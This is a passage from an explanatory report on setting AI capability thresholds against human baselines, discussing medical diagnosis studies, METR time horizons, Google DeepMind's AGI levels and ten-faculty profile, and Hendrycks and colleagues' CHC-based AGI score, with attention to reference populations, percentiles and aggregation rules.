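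Microsoft's follow-up study, which *Science* published in October 2026, tested the most disputed condition, physicians' lack of access to reference materials. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22 percent on the hard cases without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and online references. The study also added more typical cases from emergency departments.

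| Study and cases | What the physicians could consult | Physicians, percent correct | MAI-DxO, percent correct | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, hard journal cases | Nothing | 19.9 | 80 to 85.5 | 4.0 to 4.3 |
| 2026, hard journal cases | Nothing | 22 | 83 | 3.8 |
| 2026, hard journal cases | Textbooks and online references | 36 | 83 | 2.3 |
| 2026, typical emergency cases | Not stated by EconoTimes | 47 | 80 | 1.7 |

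The critics were right that the ban on references mattered. Lifting it raised the physicians' score by nearly two thirds and reduced the AI's well-known advantage from four times their accuracy to a little over twice, and the advantage was smaller still on ordinary cases. But the AI scored at least 33 points higher in every comparison, so the finding that it diagnoses simulated cases better than generalists who work alone does not depend on the testing conditions. A threshold of "better than a generalist" would have been met every time, whereas "twice as accurate as a generalist" would have been met on the hard cases but not on the emergency ones.

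The follow-up study did not settle how specialists would compare. A Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), describes the physicians as primary care doctors and general internists working individually, and objects that such hard cases normally go to specialists or teams. Microsoft announced the results as *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which suggests a comparison with the best of medicine. An oncologist with a difficult tumour case, or a hospital's weekly case conference, might do far better than 36 percent. One remedy is to test specialists only on questions in their own field, much as some dangerous-capability tests use expert virologists as their baseline.

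ARC's way of counting gives a sense of how much a team might add. The 21 physicians in the 2025 study produced 764 diagnoses of 56 cases, or about 14 per case. If each diagnosis had an independent one-in-five chance of being right, at least two doctors would have solved about 80 percent of the cases. Those cases would count as solvable by humans under the Foundation's standard for its games, which requires only two successes out of ten, and the human score would be close to MAI-DxO's. The real share is probably lower, because some cases are easy and others are too hard for nearly everyone. A team would also have to recognize which of its members was right, and the pooled figure doesn't account for that. Still, depending on the counting method, the same answers can yield a human score of 20 percent or one several times higher.

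### Software work: whose hours count

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures people by time instead of accuracy. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's researchers time people on a range of software and research-engineering tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

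P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance of success is one half. A horizon of four hours therefore doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, and it may finish in minutes. It means that a skilled person would need about four hours for the kind of task on which the model succeeds every other time.

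An hour of skilled work, like a percentile, is a familiar unit that can outlast any one benchmark, as long as someone can find longer tasks and people to time on them. Margondai and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024, and that METR found broadly similar rates in nine areas of testing. The strongest models had a horizon of around 50 minutes when Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure for METR in March 2025, and models released since then have much longer ones.

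The horizon depends on t, however, and t depends on whom METR times. Kwa and colleagues mostly timed contractors who had relevant skills but had never seen the particular code. On some real issues from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the projects' maintainers, who look after the code and know it well. An issue that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would thus take a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours. A model that could fix such issues half the time would have a horizon of 20 minutes if METR timed maintainers, but up to six hours if it timed contractors.

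The gap between contractors' and maintainers' times affects when a rule would take effect. Suppose a duty begins when a model's horizon reaches eight hours, and the gap is the same for tasks of every length. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings, and a factor of 18 is 4.2. At seven months per doubling, a rule based on maintainers' time would take effect 16 to 29 months later than one based on contractors' time. If horizons doubled every four months instead, the delay would be 9 to 17 months.

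The right group depends on the purpose of the comparison. Contractors are more like a model, which usually hasn't worked on the project before, and they are also a fair stand-in for new employees. For a rule about AI taking over research inside an AI company, the relevant group is staff who already know the code, because they do that work now. Models can also be familiar with a project. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence from SWE-bench, a widely used test built from real software issues, that models can name the faulty file from the description alone far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others. This suggests that they remember those projects from training. If so, the model has some of a maintainer's advantage, and a contractor who is new to the code is too low a baseline.

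Human baselines also depend on how researchers treat failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues generally measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. Someone who gave up after ten hours therefore does not affect the measured length, even though the failure is good evidence that the task is long. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical worker, which shortens the model's horizon. ARC-AGI-3's baseline also leaves out failures, because it ranks only players who finished a level. Similar choices affect accuracy scores. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, experts scored 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding mistakes they later recognized, so a model at 70 percent would be above or below the experts depending on whether those mistakes count.

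The model's failures matter as much as the people's, and a 50 percent success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the horizon for 80 percent success is roughly a quarter of the horizon for 50 percent. Setting β to 1 in the formula above reproduces that ratio. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent would then have a one-hour horizon at 80 percent and a horizon of less than two and a half minutes at 99 percent. The last figure extrapolates far beyond what the tests can measure precisely, but the horizon clearly shortens as the required reliability rises. The right reliability also differs between rules, because an employer needs a worker who nearly always succeeds, while an attacker who can try a hundred times needs a model that succeeds only occasionally.

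The time limit can even reverse whether AI or humans score higher. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering problems, Margondai and colleagues report that the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. An evaluator who allowed only two hours would therefore have reported AI well above expert level, even though experts were still ahead when given more time. Those agents date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, so the point at which humans overtake agents has surely moved.

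## Google DeepMind's percentile levels for general AI

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a percentile scale for all cognitive work, whereas bar exams, diagnoses and software tasks each test one kind. Their "Levels of AGI" scheme grades systems on their progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as capable as people at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, hoped that shared definitions would help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria, and cited the standard levels of driving automation as a precedent.

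A Google DeepMind paper of March 2026 proposed a way to take the measurements. It compares AI with a different group of people and replaces the single level with a profile of ten scores.

### The 2023 levels

The scheme rates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) separately from generality (the range of tasks it can do at that level). Being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. Morris and colleagues say the key prerequisites for AGI include being able to learn new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

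| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
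| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled" adults are those who have the skill the task requires. Morris and colleagues, for example, would compare a system's English writing only with writing by adults who are literate and fluent in English. The reference population therefore changes with the task, and someone has to decide how much skill is enough to count. "Skilled chess players" could mean everyone who knows the rules or only those who enter tournaments, and a program that beats 90 percent of the larger group might lose to most of the smaller one.

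Morris and colleagues don't always use their own comparison group. Their Expert level requires a system to outperform 90 percent of people skilled at the task. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people aren't skilled at drawing.

A general system is Competent if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Hardly any human would qualify if the tasks included auditing accounts, translating Korean and scoring a string quartet, because nobody has more than a small fraction of such skills. The level is therefore closer to the combined abilities of a staff of ordinary professionals than to those of any one member.

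Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, how many a system must pass, and whether particular levels should have compulsory tasks, such as learning a new skill. They say that a system that passes most of a suitable benchmark has the matching level of generality for practical purposes. But they also expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100 percent. A system that reached the skilled median on 70 of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI under a majority rule but not under a rule that required 90. Morris and colleagues add that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is a way to show that the system is not an AGI.

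The Google DeepMind researchers chose not to propose a benchmark because developing one is complex and needs a wide range of perspectives. They recommend that any benchmark be "living", with testers continuing to add tasks. That makes it harder to train a system for the test, but if a law relied on such a benchmark, a system could gain or lose a legal status without changing. A regulator would have to specify a dated version of the benchmark.

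### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of the missing procedure. It draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide cognition into ten faculties. The eight basic ones are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

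Evaluators would give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Developers would never have seen the tasks, so they couldn't train on them, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. For each faculty, the evaluators would report the percentage of this sample that the system outperforms.

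Giving each person and each system a single score per faculty also requires a rule for aggregating task results. The simplest option is to combine the results directly, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty might be more informative. Either way, a faculty score can hide differences among the abilities it covers. Memory, for instance, includes knowing legal and medical facts, recalling the order in which events happened, and remembering to buy milk on the next trip to the shop.

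Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. But internet search turns a test of historical memory into a test of searching. They would decide how to handle this for each test, and require only that human participants get the same tools as the AI.

### From skilled adults to a representative sample

Burnell and colleagues would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want a broad sample, but they limit it to adults with this education because they also want to measure abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. They don't say which country's population the sample should represent.

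The education requirement raises the threshold somewhat. If it excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of adults, the sample's median would be at the 60th percentile of all adults. The actual effect would be smaller, because many people who left school early would outscore some who stayed.

For abilities that nearly every adult has, such as paying attention or following a conversation, "skilled adults" and this sample are much the same people, but for rarer skills the two groups are very different. The table assumes that everyone with a skill outscores everyone without it.

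| Share of the sample with the skill | Median skilled adult's percentile in the whole sample | 90th-percentile skilled adult's percentile in the whole sample | Percentile among skilled adults of a system at the sample's 99th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 75 | 95 | 98 |
| 10% | 95 | 99 | 90 |
| 5% | 97.5 | 99.5 | 80 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 99.9 | 0 |

If 5 percent of the sample can program, a system that writes code better than 96 percent of the sample beats all the non-programmers but only a fifth of the programmers, which is well short of Competent on the 2023 scale. If only 1 percent can do a task, a system at the 99th percentile may be no better than the weakest person who can do it at all. This problem matters for the 2026 framework because its abilities include coding, law and medicine. A high percentile in the representative sample is evidence of broad human ability,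 but a rule about replacing programmers or assisting virologists needs programmers or virologists as its reference population.

The representative sample has an important advantage over skilled adults because the same people can take every test. The ten percentiles then refer to one population, and researchers can see how often the same person scores high in different faculties.

### Why the 99th percentile and not the best person

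The most demanding profile that Burnell and colleagues describe is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They say that a system with this profile could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range of cognition, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample captures everything people can do. Matching the best score in the sample on every faculty would be a stronger test, but they prefer the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

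On a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the true 99th percentile is a score of about 135. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the estimate would fall between about 131 and 138 in 95 percent of samples. The highest score would vary much more, from about 140 to 161, because it depends on one exceptional or lucky person. Its average also rises with sample size, from 138 for 100 people to 149 for 1,000 and 158 for 10,000. A developer's system could therefore beat the sample maximum more easily if the evaluators tested fewer people.

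The 2023 scale has the same problem at the top, where Superhuman means better than 100 percent of humans. No sample can establish that directly, although a world championship comes close in chess. Google DeepMind's later *From AGI to ASI* instead compares a superintelligent system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, according to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and an author of both frameworks, also led *From AGI to ASI*. Comparing a system with an organization avoids the ceiling of a percentile scale, which a system reaches once it outscores everyone, but it no longer places the system in a distribution of individuals.

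### Above the median in every faculty

Burnell and colleagues also describe a system that scores above the sample's median in all ten faculties. Few people meet that standard, although it sounds like a description of an ordinary person.

A person has a one-in-two chance of being above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the chance of being above the median in all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so the actual chance is higher.

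Suppose that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. One can picture a person's score in faculty *i* as the sum of two parts, a general ability G that contributes to all ten faculties and a specific ability Sᵢ that contributes only to that one:

score in faculty *i* = G + Sᵢ

G and the ten specific abilities vary independently, and each follows the same normal curve with a median of zero. Half of the variation in each faculty comes from G, which gives the correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median in faculty *i* when Sᵢ is greater than −G, and above it in all ten when −G is smaller than all ten specific abilities. Because the curve is symmetrical, −G follows the same distribution as the specific abilities. Each of these eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that −G is the smallest is 1 in 11. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance would be about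 1 in 27.

Higher percentiles are far more demanding:

| Percentile required in all ten faculties | People who reach it if the faculties are independent | People who reach it if every pair has a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50th | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 90th | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 620 |
| 99th | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 106,000 |

Even with substantial correlations between faculties, a representative sample of 1,000 people would probably contain nobody at the 99th percentile in every faculty. A system with that profile would be more capable overall than nearly any individual, which fits Burnell and colleagues' description.

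Google DeepMind says that a system above the median in every faculty can match at least half of the sample, which is easy to misread. The claim is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. If scores in every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median in all ten would outscore about 1 person in 11 in every faculty, and about 1 in 11 would outscore the system in every faculty. The other nine would each be better than the system in some faculties and worse in others.

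People's abilities are uneven too. On the same assumptions, the typical person's weakest faculty is at about the 14th percentile, meaning that half of all people fall below that level in at least one faculty. A legislator who wanted a duty to begin when AI was as good all round as an ordinary person would therefore need to require about the 14th percentile in every faculty, rather than the 50th.

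Measurement error makes the all-faculties rule even stricter. Suppose a system's true score is 105 in every faculty, at about the 63rd percentile, and each test has a standard error of measurement of 5 points. The system has an 84 percent chance of scoring above the median on any one test, but only an 18 percent chance of doing so on all ten, if the errors are independent. Evaluators would wrongly conclude more than four times out of five that it was below the median in at least one faculty. Longer tests and repeated runs would reduce this error.

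The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Once a sample of people had taken all ten sets of tests, a regulator could count how many would meet a proposed rule. That count would be worth publishing next to any such threshold, whether the rule required a minimum score in every faculty, a minimum average, or a minimum number of passes.

### Uneven profiles

When a threshold requires every faculty to reach the cut-off, a system's weakest faculty determines whether it qualifies. This matters because AI systems tend to be uneven, far above people in some domains and below them in others, a pattern the literature calls "jagged". Morris and colleagues saw this in the language models of 2023, which they rated Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy.

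The best models are much stronger now but still make elementary mistakes. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. The exam has 544 prompts about such things as counting blocks or reading a sign, in groups of one original question and three variations. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

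Converting that score to a percentile would require human results on the same prompts. If most adults got nearly everything right, 92.4 percent would be well below the median, and a few careless answers could move a person or model across much of the distribution. Percentiles are a poor measure on tasks this easy, and the error rate is more informative.

An all-faculties rule, like a requirement for human-level ability at everything, would take effect too late for dangers that come from a few strong abilities. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Yet they associate the most extreme risks with their top two levels of general AI, which a system reaches only by being exceptional at most tasks. An all-faculties rule makes more sense where a weakness in one faculty limits the consequences,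 as when a worker's job requires every faculty.

Burnell and colleagues don't claim to know how much each faculty matters in practice. They see good theoretical reasons to expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. They also say developers should test a system directly on the work it will do. Both points are reasons to use the profile to explain a system's strengths and weaknesses, and to base a specific legal duty on a specific task.

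### Human data since the framework

When the framework came out, Burnell and colleagues saw large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to fill these gaps and another in tests of executive functions. The competition ran on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, and offered $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design new tests.

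One of the winning entries in executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one game, a player can either gather gold or spend several turns building a farm. A Claude Haiku model noted that its farm could no longer be finished in time and called the decision to build it a critical mistake, but kept building it. In another set of games, modelled on Pokémon battles, the player must work out hidden strengths and weaknesses. According to zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, all five people who tried the Pokémon-style games found them easy.

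Five people are enough to show that a game is playable, but too few to show where a model ranks among adults. Even in a random sample, the best of the five could plausibly be anywhere from the 48th to the 99th percentile. The games are also public online, so they don't meet the requirement for held-out tasks. zxsimon adds that a model's score depends on the tester's prompts as well as its ability, and would prefer to report results over a range of prompts.

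Other researchers have collected more human data, though for different purposes. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares language models with three groups of people who have at least a secondary education, close to the minimum that Burnell and colleagues propose. The best model outscored all three groups on 9 of 13 cognitive functions, but models lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. The range of scores, averaged over the functions, was 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. Some of that difference comes from comparing groups with individual models, since a group's score hides the differences among its members. For the same reason, outscoring a group doesn't show what percentage of its members a model would beat.

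*CogBattery* (2026) covers 54 models and takes its human data from the study that introduced each task. This makes it easier to get human results on many tasks, but the participants differ between studies, so their scores can't show how many individuals are above the median on every task. *CogGym* (2026) draws on experiments from more than 30 laboratories, but measures whether models behave like the human participants rather than whether they answer correctly. A model that avoided the usual human errors would be less humanlike on this measure but more capable on a percentile scale.

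None of these projects gives one representative sample of adults a set of tests covering all ten faculties. Until somebody does, the 2026 framework will have a method for calculating a system's percentiles but not the norms needed to use it.

### Criticisms and replies

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a study of how institutions could judge claims that AGI has arrived, rates the 2023 scheme highly for making breadth an explicit requirement. But it finds the mapping from percentiles to levels incomplete. The scheme sets cut-offs at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles but gives no procedure for finding a system's percentile on each task. It also gives little reason to think that risks change at those points. For example, Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job losses without showing that these would begin at the 90th percentile rather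 than the 70th.

Google DeepMind's researchers could reply that they set out to provide a common vocabulary and said that a benchmark would have to come later. The 2026 framework also avoids part of the problem by reporting percentiles without naming levels, so a regulator can choose a cut-off suited to a particular harm, though it would still have to justify that choice.

A second objection is to the division of systems into "narrow" and "general". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose a six-step scale, from no ability in any domain to ability across the entire range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which plays one game, is on the step for a single speciality, while a Waymo self-driving car is one step higher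 because driving involves a group of related tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale separates such systems better, but its boundaries are also vague. A system reaches the second-highest step when it can "successfully operate" across the majority of human cognitive domains, but the scale again doesn't specify the domains or what counts as success. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are on the same step, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the Claude model more autonomous and better at complex goals. It is therefore hard to judge what a system can do from its breadth without also measuring its performance. Morris and colleagues had already recommended that developers publish a system's mixture of performance levels along with its overall grade, and the ten-faculty profile does this more fully.

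The remaining criticism is about who does the grading. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote the 2023 scheme and placed the company's own Bard and Gemini on it, with no outside body to verify the result or hear an appeal. Aguilera Briones calls this a fact about governance, not evidence of bad faith. The critique is one person's assessment, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. Google DeepMind gave its own models the same low grade as its competitors' models, which is mildly reassuring. But a company may benefit from a low grade when a high one brings legal duties, or from a high grade when it is looking for investors. Legg and two other leaders of the company introduced its new DeepMind Institute with the words "As we near AGI", but the ten-faculty framework has not yet produced a public measurement to support that judgement.

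OpenAI and Microsoft have already had to deal with this problem in a contract with a great deal of money at stake. As Aguilera Briones recounts, their partnership made some commercial rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and at first OpenAI was apparently to decide. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made much less depend on that decision, and the remaining payments were no longer tied to technological milestones. The AGI trigger may have been unworkable, but the companies didn't say why they changed the terms, so the episode doesn't prove it.

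Burnell and colleagues partly answer the criticism by requiring independent audits of the tasks and the results. For a legal threshold, the auditor would also need to independently choose the tasks, recruit the human sample and set the aggregation rule, since each of these can change whether a system meets the threshold even if its answers stay the same.

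## Testing AI with human intelligence batteries

Google DeepMind's ten-faculty framework still lacks norms, but psychologists have been norming tests of human intelligence for more than a century. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts those tests to AI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent, with 100 meaning AGI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His 32 co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory behind the tests.

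### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Later psychologists gave people large collections of tests and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the results in three levels. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a route on a map, are at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme, as Fourati notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

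These correlations make a short test useful. An hour of pattern puzzles helps predict how a person will do at school or work, although neither involves such puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that this holds for AI. They give each of ten broad abilities the same weight because they don't know which matter most in a machine.

### Ten components and the scores of two models

| Component (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
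| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Explain a basic idea in economics | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
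| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Fold a flat pattern into a cube mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models score zero for long-term memory storage because they could not carry what they learned in one session into the next. The tester presents a name, a story or a procedure, gives the system at least 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about it in a new session with external tools switched off. Many AI products now save written notes between sessions, but the test has no rule on whether such notes are part of the system or an external tool, and up to ten points depend on how they are classified.

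In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory if it runs inside software that helps it act as an agent, but he doubts that it would reach 100 percent. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so GPT-5's score of 57 percent is a poor guide to what the best systems would score now.

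Hendrycks and colleagues define their battery by describing tasks, giving examples and sometimes naming a benchmark, and they expect evaluators to use the best tests available at the time. Because the tests can change, the battery is hard to train for, as a living benchmark is. But Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that different graders may arrive at different scores, which would be a serious problem if a legal duty began at, say, 60 percent.

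### How on-the-spot reasoning earns its ten points

| Part | Points available | What earns them | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | 2 | 86 percent on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices: 2 points for a version in words, 2 for one in pictures | 2 |
| Theory of mind (working out what others know or believe) | 2 | At least 87.5 percent on one benchmark and 85.4 percent on another | 2 |
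| Planning | 1 | At least 90 percent on each of two planning benchmarks | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning | 0 |

This component uses several kinds of cut-off, with percentiles only for induction. The cut-offs for deduction and theory of mind are human accuracies that other researchers reported for those benchmarks. The planning cut-off is a fixed 90 percent with no stated human equivalent, and the card-sorting cut-off is a maximum number of errors.

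In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and chooses the piece that completes it. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in two formats. For each format, they average the system's percentiles on the two sets. They award no points for an average below the 50th percentile, one point for an average from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points for the 90th or above.

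The choice between averaging percentiles and averaging scores also matters here. A system at the 99th percentile on one set and the 80th on the other has an average percentile of 89.5 and gets one point. If the underlying scores were normally distributed, averaging them instead would put the system at about the 94th percentile, and it would get two points.

Other components have similarly sharp thresholds. A system gets four points for avoiding invented facts if it gives false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions on the SimpleQA benchmark, and otherwise gets none. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 percent. Cutting that to 6 percent would be a large improvement but wouldn't add a point.

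### What an educated adult would score

Hendrycks and colleagues do not report testing any human sample on the whole battery, and they give no score for an ordinary educated adult. They describe 100 percent as the score of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, rather than someone with only a college degree. This is a much higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests.

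The scoring rules imply a rough ceiling on the average adult's score. A system earns each of the ten speed points by matching the average well-educated adult, and each of six fluency points, for tasks such as listing round objects in a minute, by matching the typical one. About half of well-educated adults fall below their group's average on any one test, so they would lose about 8 of these 16 points on average, whether or not the same people fell short on every test. Their average total could therefore not be much above 92.

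They would lose more elsewhere. Full marks in mathematics require competition geometry and multivariate calculus, and full marks for induction require the 90th percentile in both formats. Visual processing includes three points for producing images and short videos, which few people could do without a camera or software. (Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this part is not a direct analogue of a human ability.)

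GPT-5's 57 percent is a share of the available points, and converting it to a percentile requires the distribution of human scores. If educated adults averaged 60 percent on the battery with a standard deviation of 10 points, GPT-5 would be at the 38th percentile. If they averaged 85 percent with the same spread, it would be below the 1st. The published scores don't show which is closer to the truth. The score also doesn't measure how much of the development work is done, because some points are harder to earn than others. Khoja (one of Hendrycks's co-authors) and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to supply most of the missing points but say that long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough.

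### How a high total can hide a zero

Since the total is a simple sum, points from one component can replace points missing from another. GPT-5 scores above half despite getting zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with full marks in the other nine components would reach 90 percent, and say it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

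Any threshold below 100 percent allows some trade-off between abilities. Khoja forecasts a 50 percent chance that a public model will reach 95 percent by the end of 2028. A system at that level could not score zero on a whole component, but it could still lack all four points for associative memory, which includes remembering a user's name, preferences and corrections.

Whether a system meets a threshold can depend on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine components shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score about 51 percent instead of 57. A rule that took effect at 55 percent would then no longer cover it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

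Fourati proposes penalizing uneven profiles with a family of averages called power means:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten component scores, and p controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. Lower values of p give still more weight to the weakest components. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 percent (Fourati's figure for its ordinary average) to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 percent to 7 percent.

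Fourati considers these lower figures more realistic, partly because they are close to the models' scores on two hard reasoning benchmarks. That is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. The result also depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Replacing it with 1 percent would give about 39 percent. A regulator concerned about weak components could more simply require a minimum score in each.

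### Whether a score means the same in a model as in a person

If someone did give the battery to thousands of adults, a regulator could convert an AI system's score to a percentile, but would also need to know that the score measured the same ability in the system as in the adults. This requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the intended ability in those taking it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that policymakers care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark. Yet changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can drastically alter a model's performance.

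Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each possible score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with a standard model of a test question:

score = α + λ × ability + error

The constant α is the score of a test-taker of average ability, and λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Measurement invariance requires α, λ and the pattern of errors to be the same for people and models. The same equation can describe a whole test. Suppose α is 50 and λ is 10 for people, with ability measured in standard deviations from the human average. A person who scores 70 is two standard deviations above average, at about the 98th percentile. If α is 60 for models, perhaps because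 they practised on many similar questions, a model that scores 70 is only one standard deviation above the human average, at about the 84th percentile. The test could still rank models correctly against each other, but it would place all of them too high relative to people.

Raven's matrices, by contrast, can understate a model's reasoning. Nearly everyone who takes the test can see the patterns clearly, so a person's score mostly reflects reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on the picture version, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when they got the same puzzles as text. A low score on the picture version therefore reflects a model's ability to read images more than its reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott also cite an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. Models did much worse on the larger versions,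 though people would hardly notice the change.

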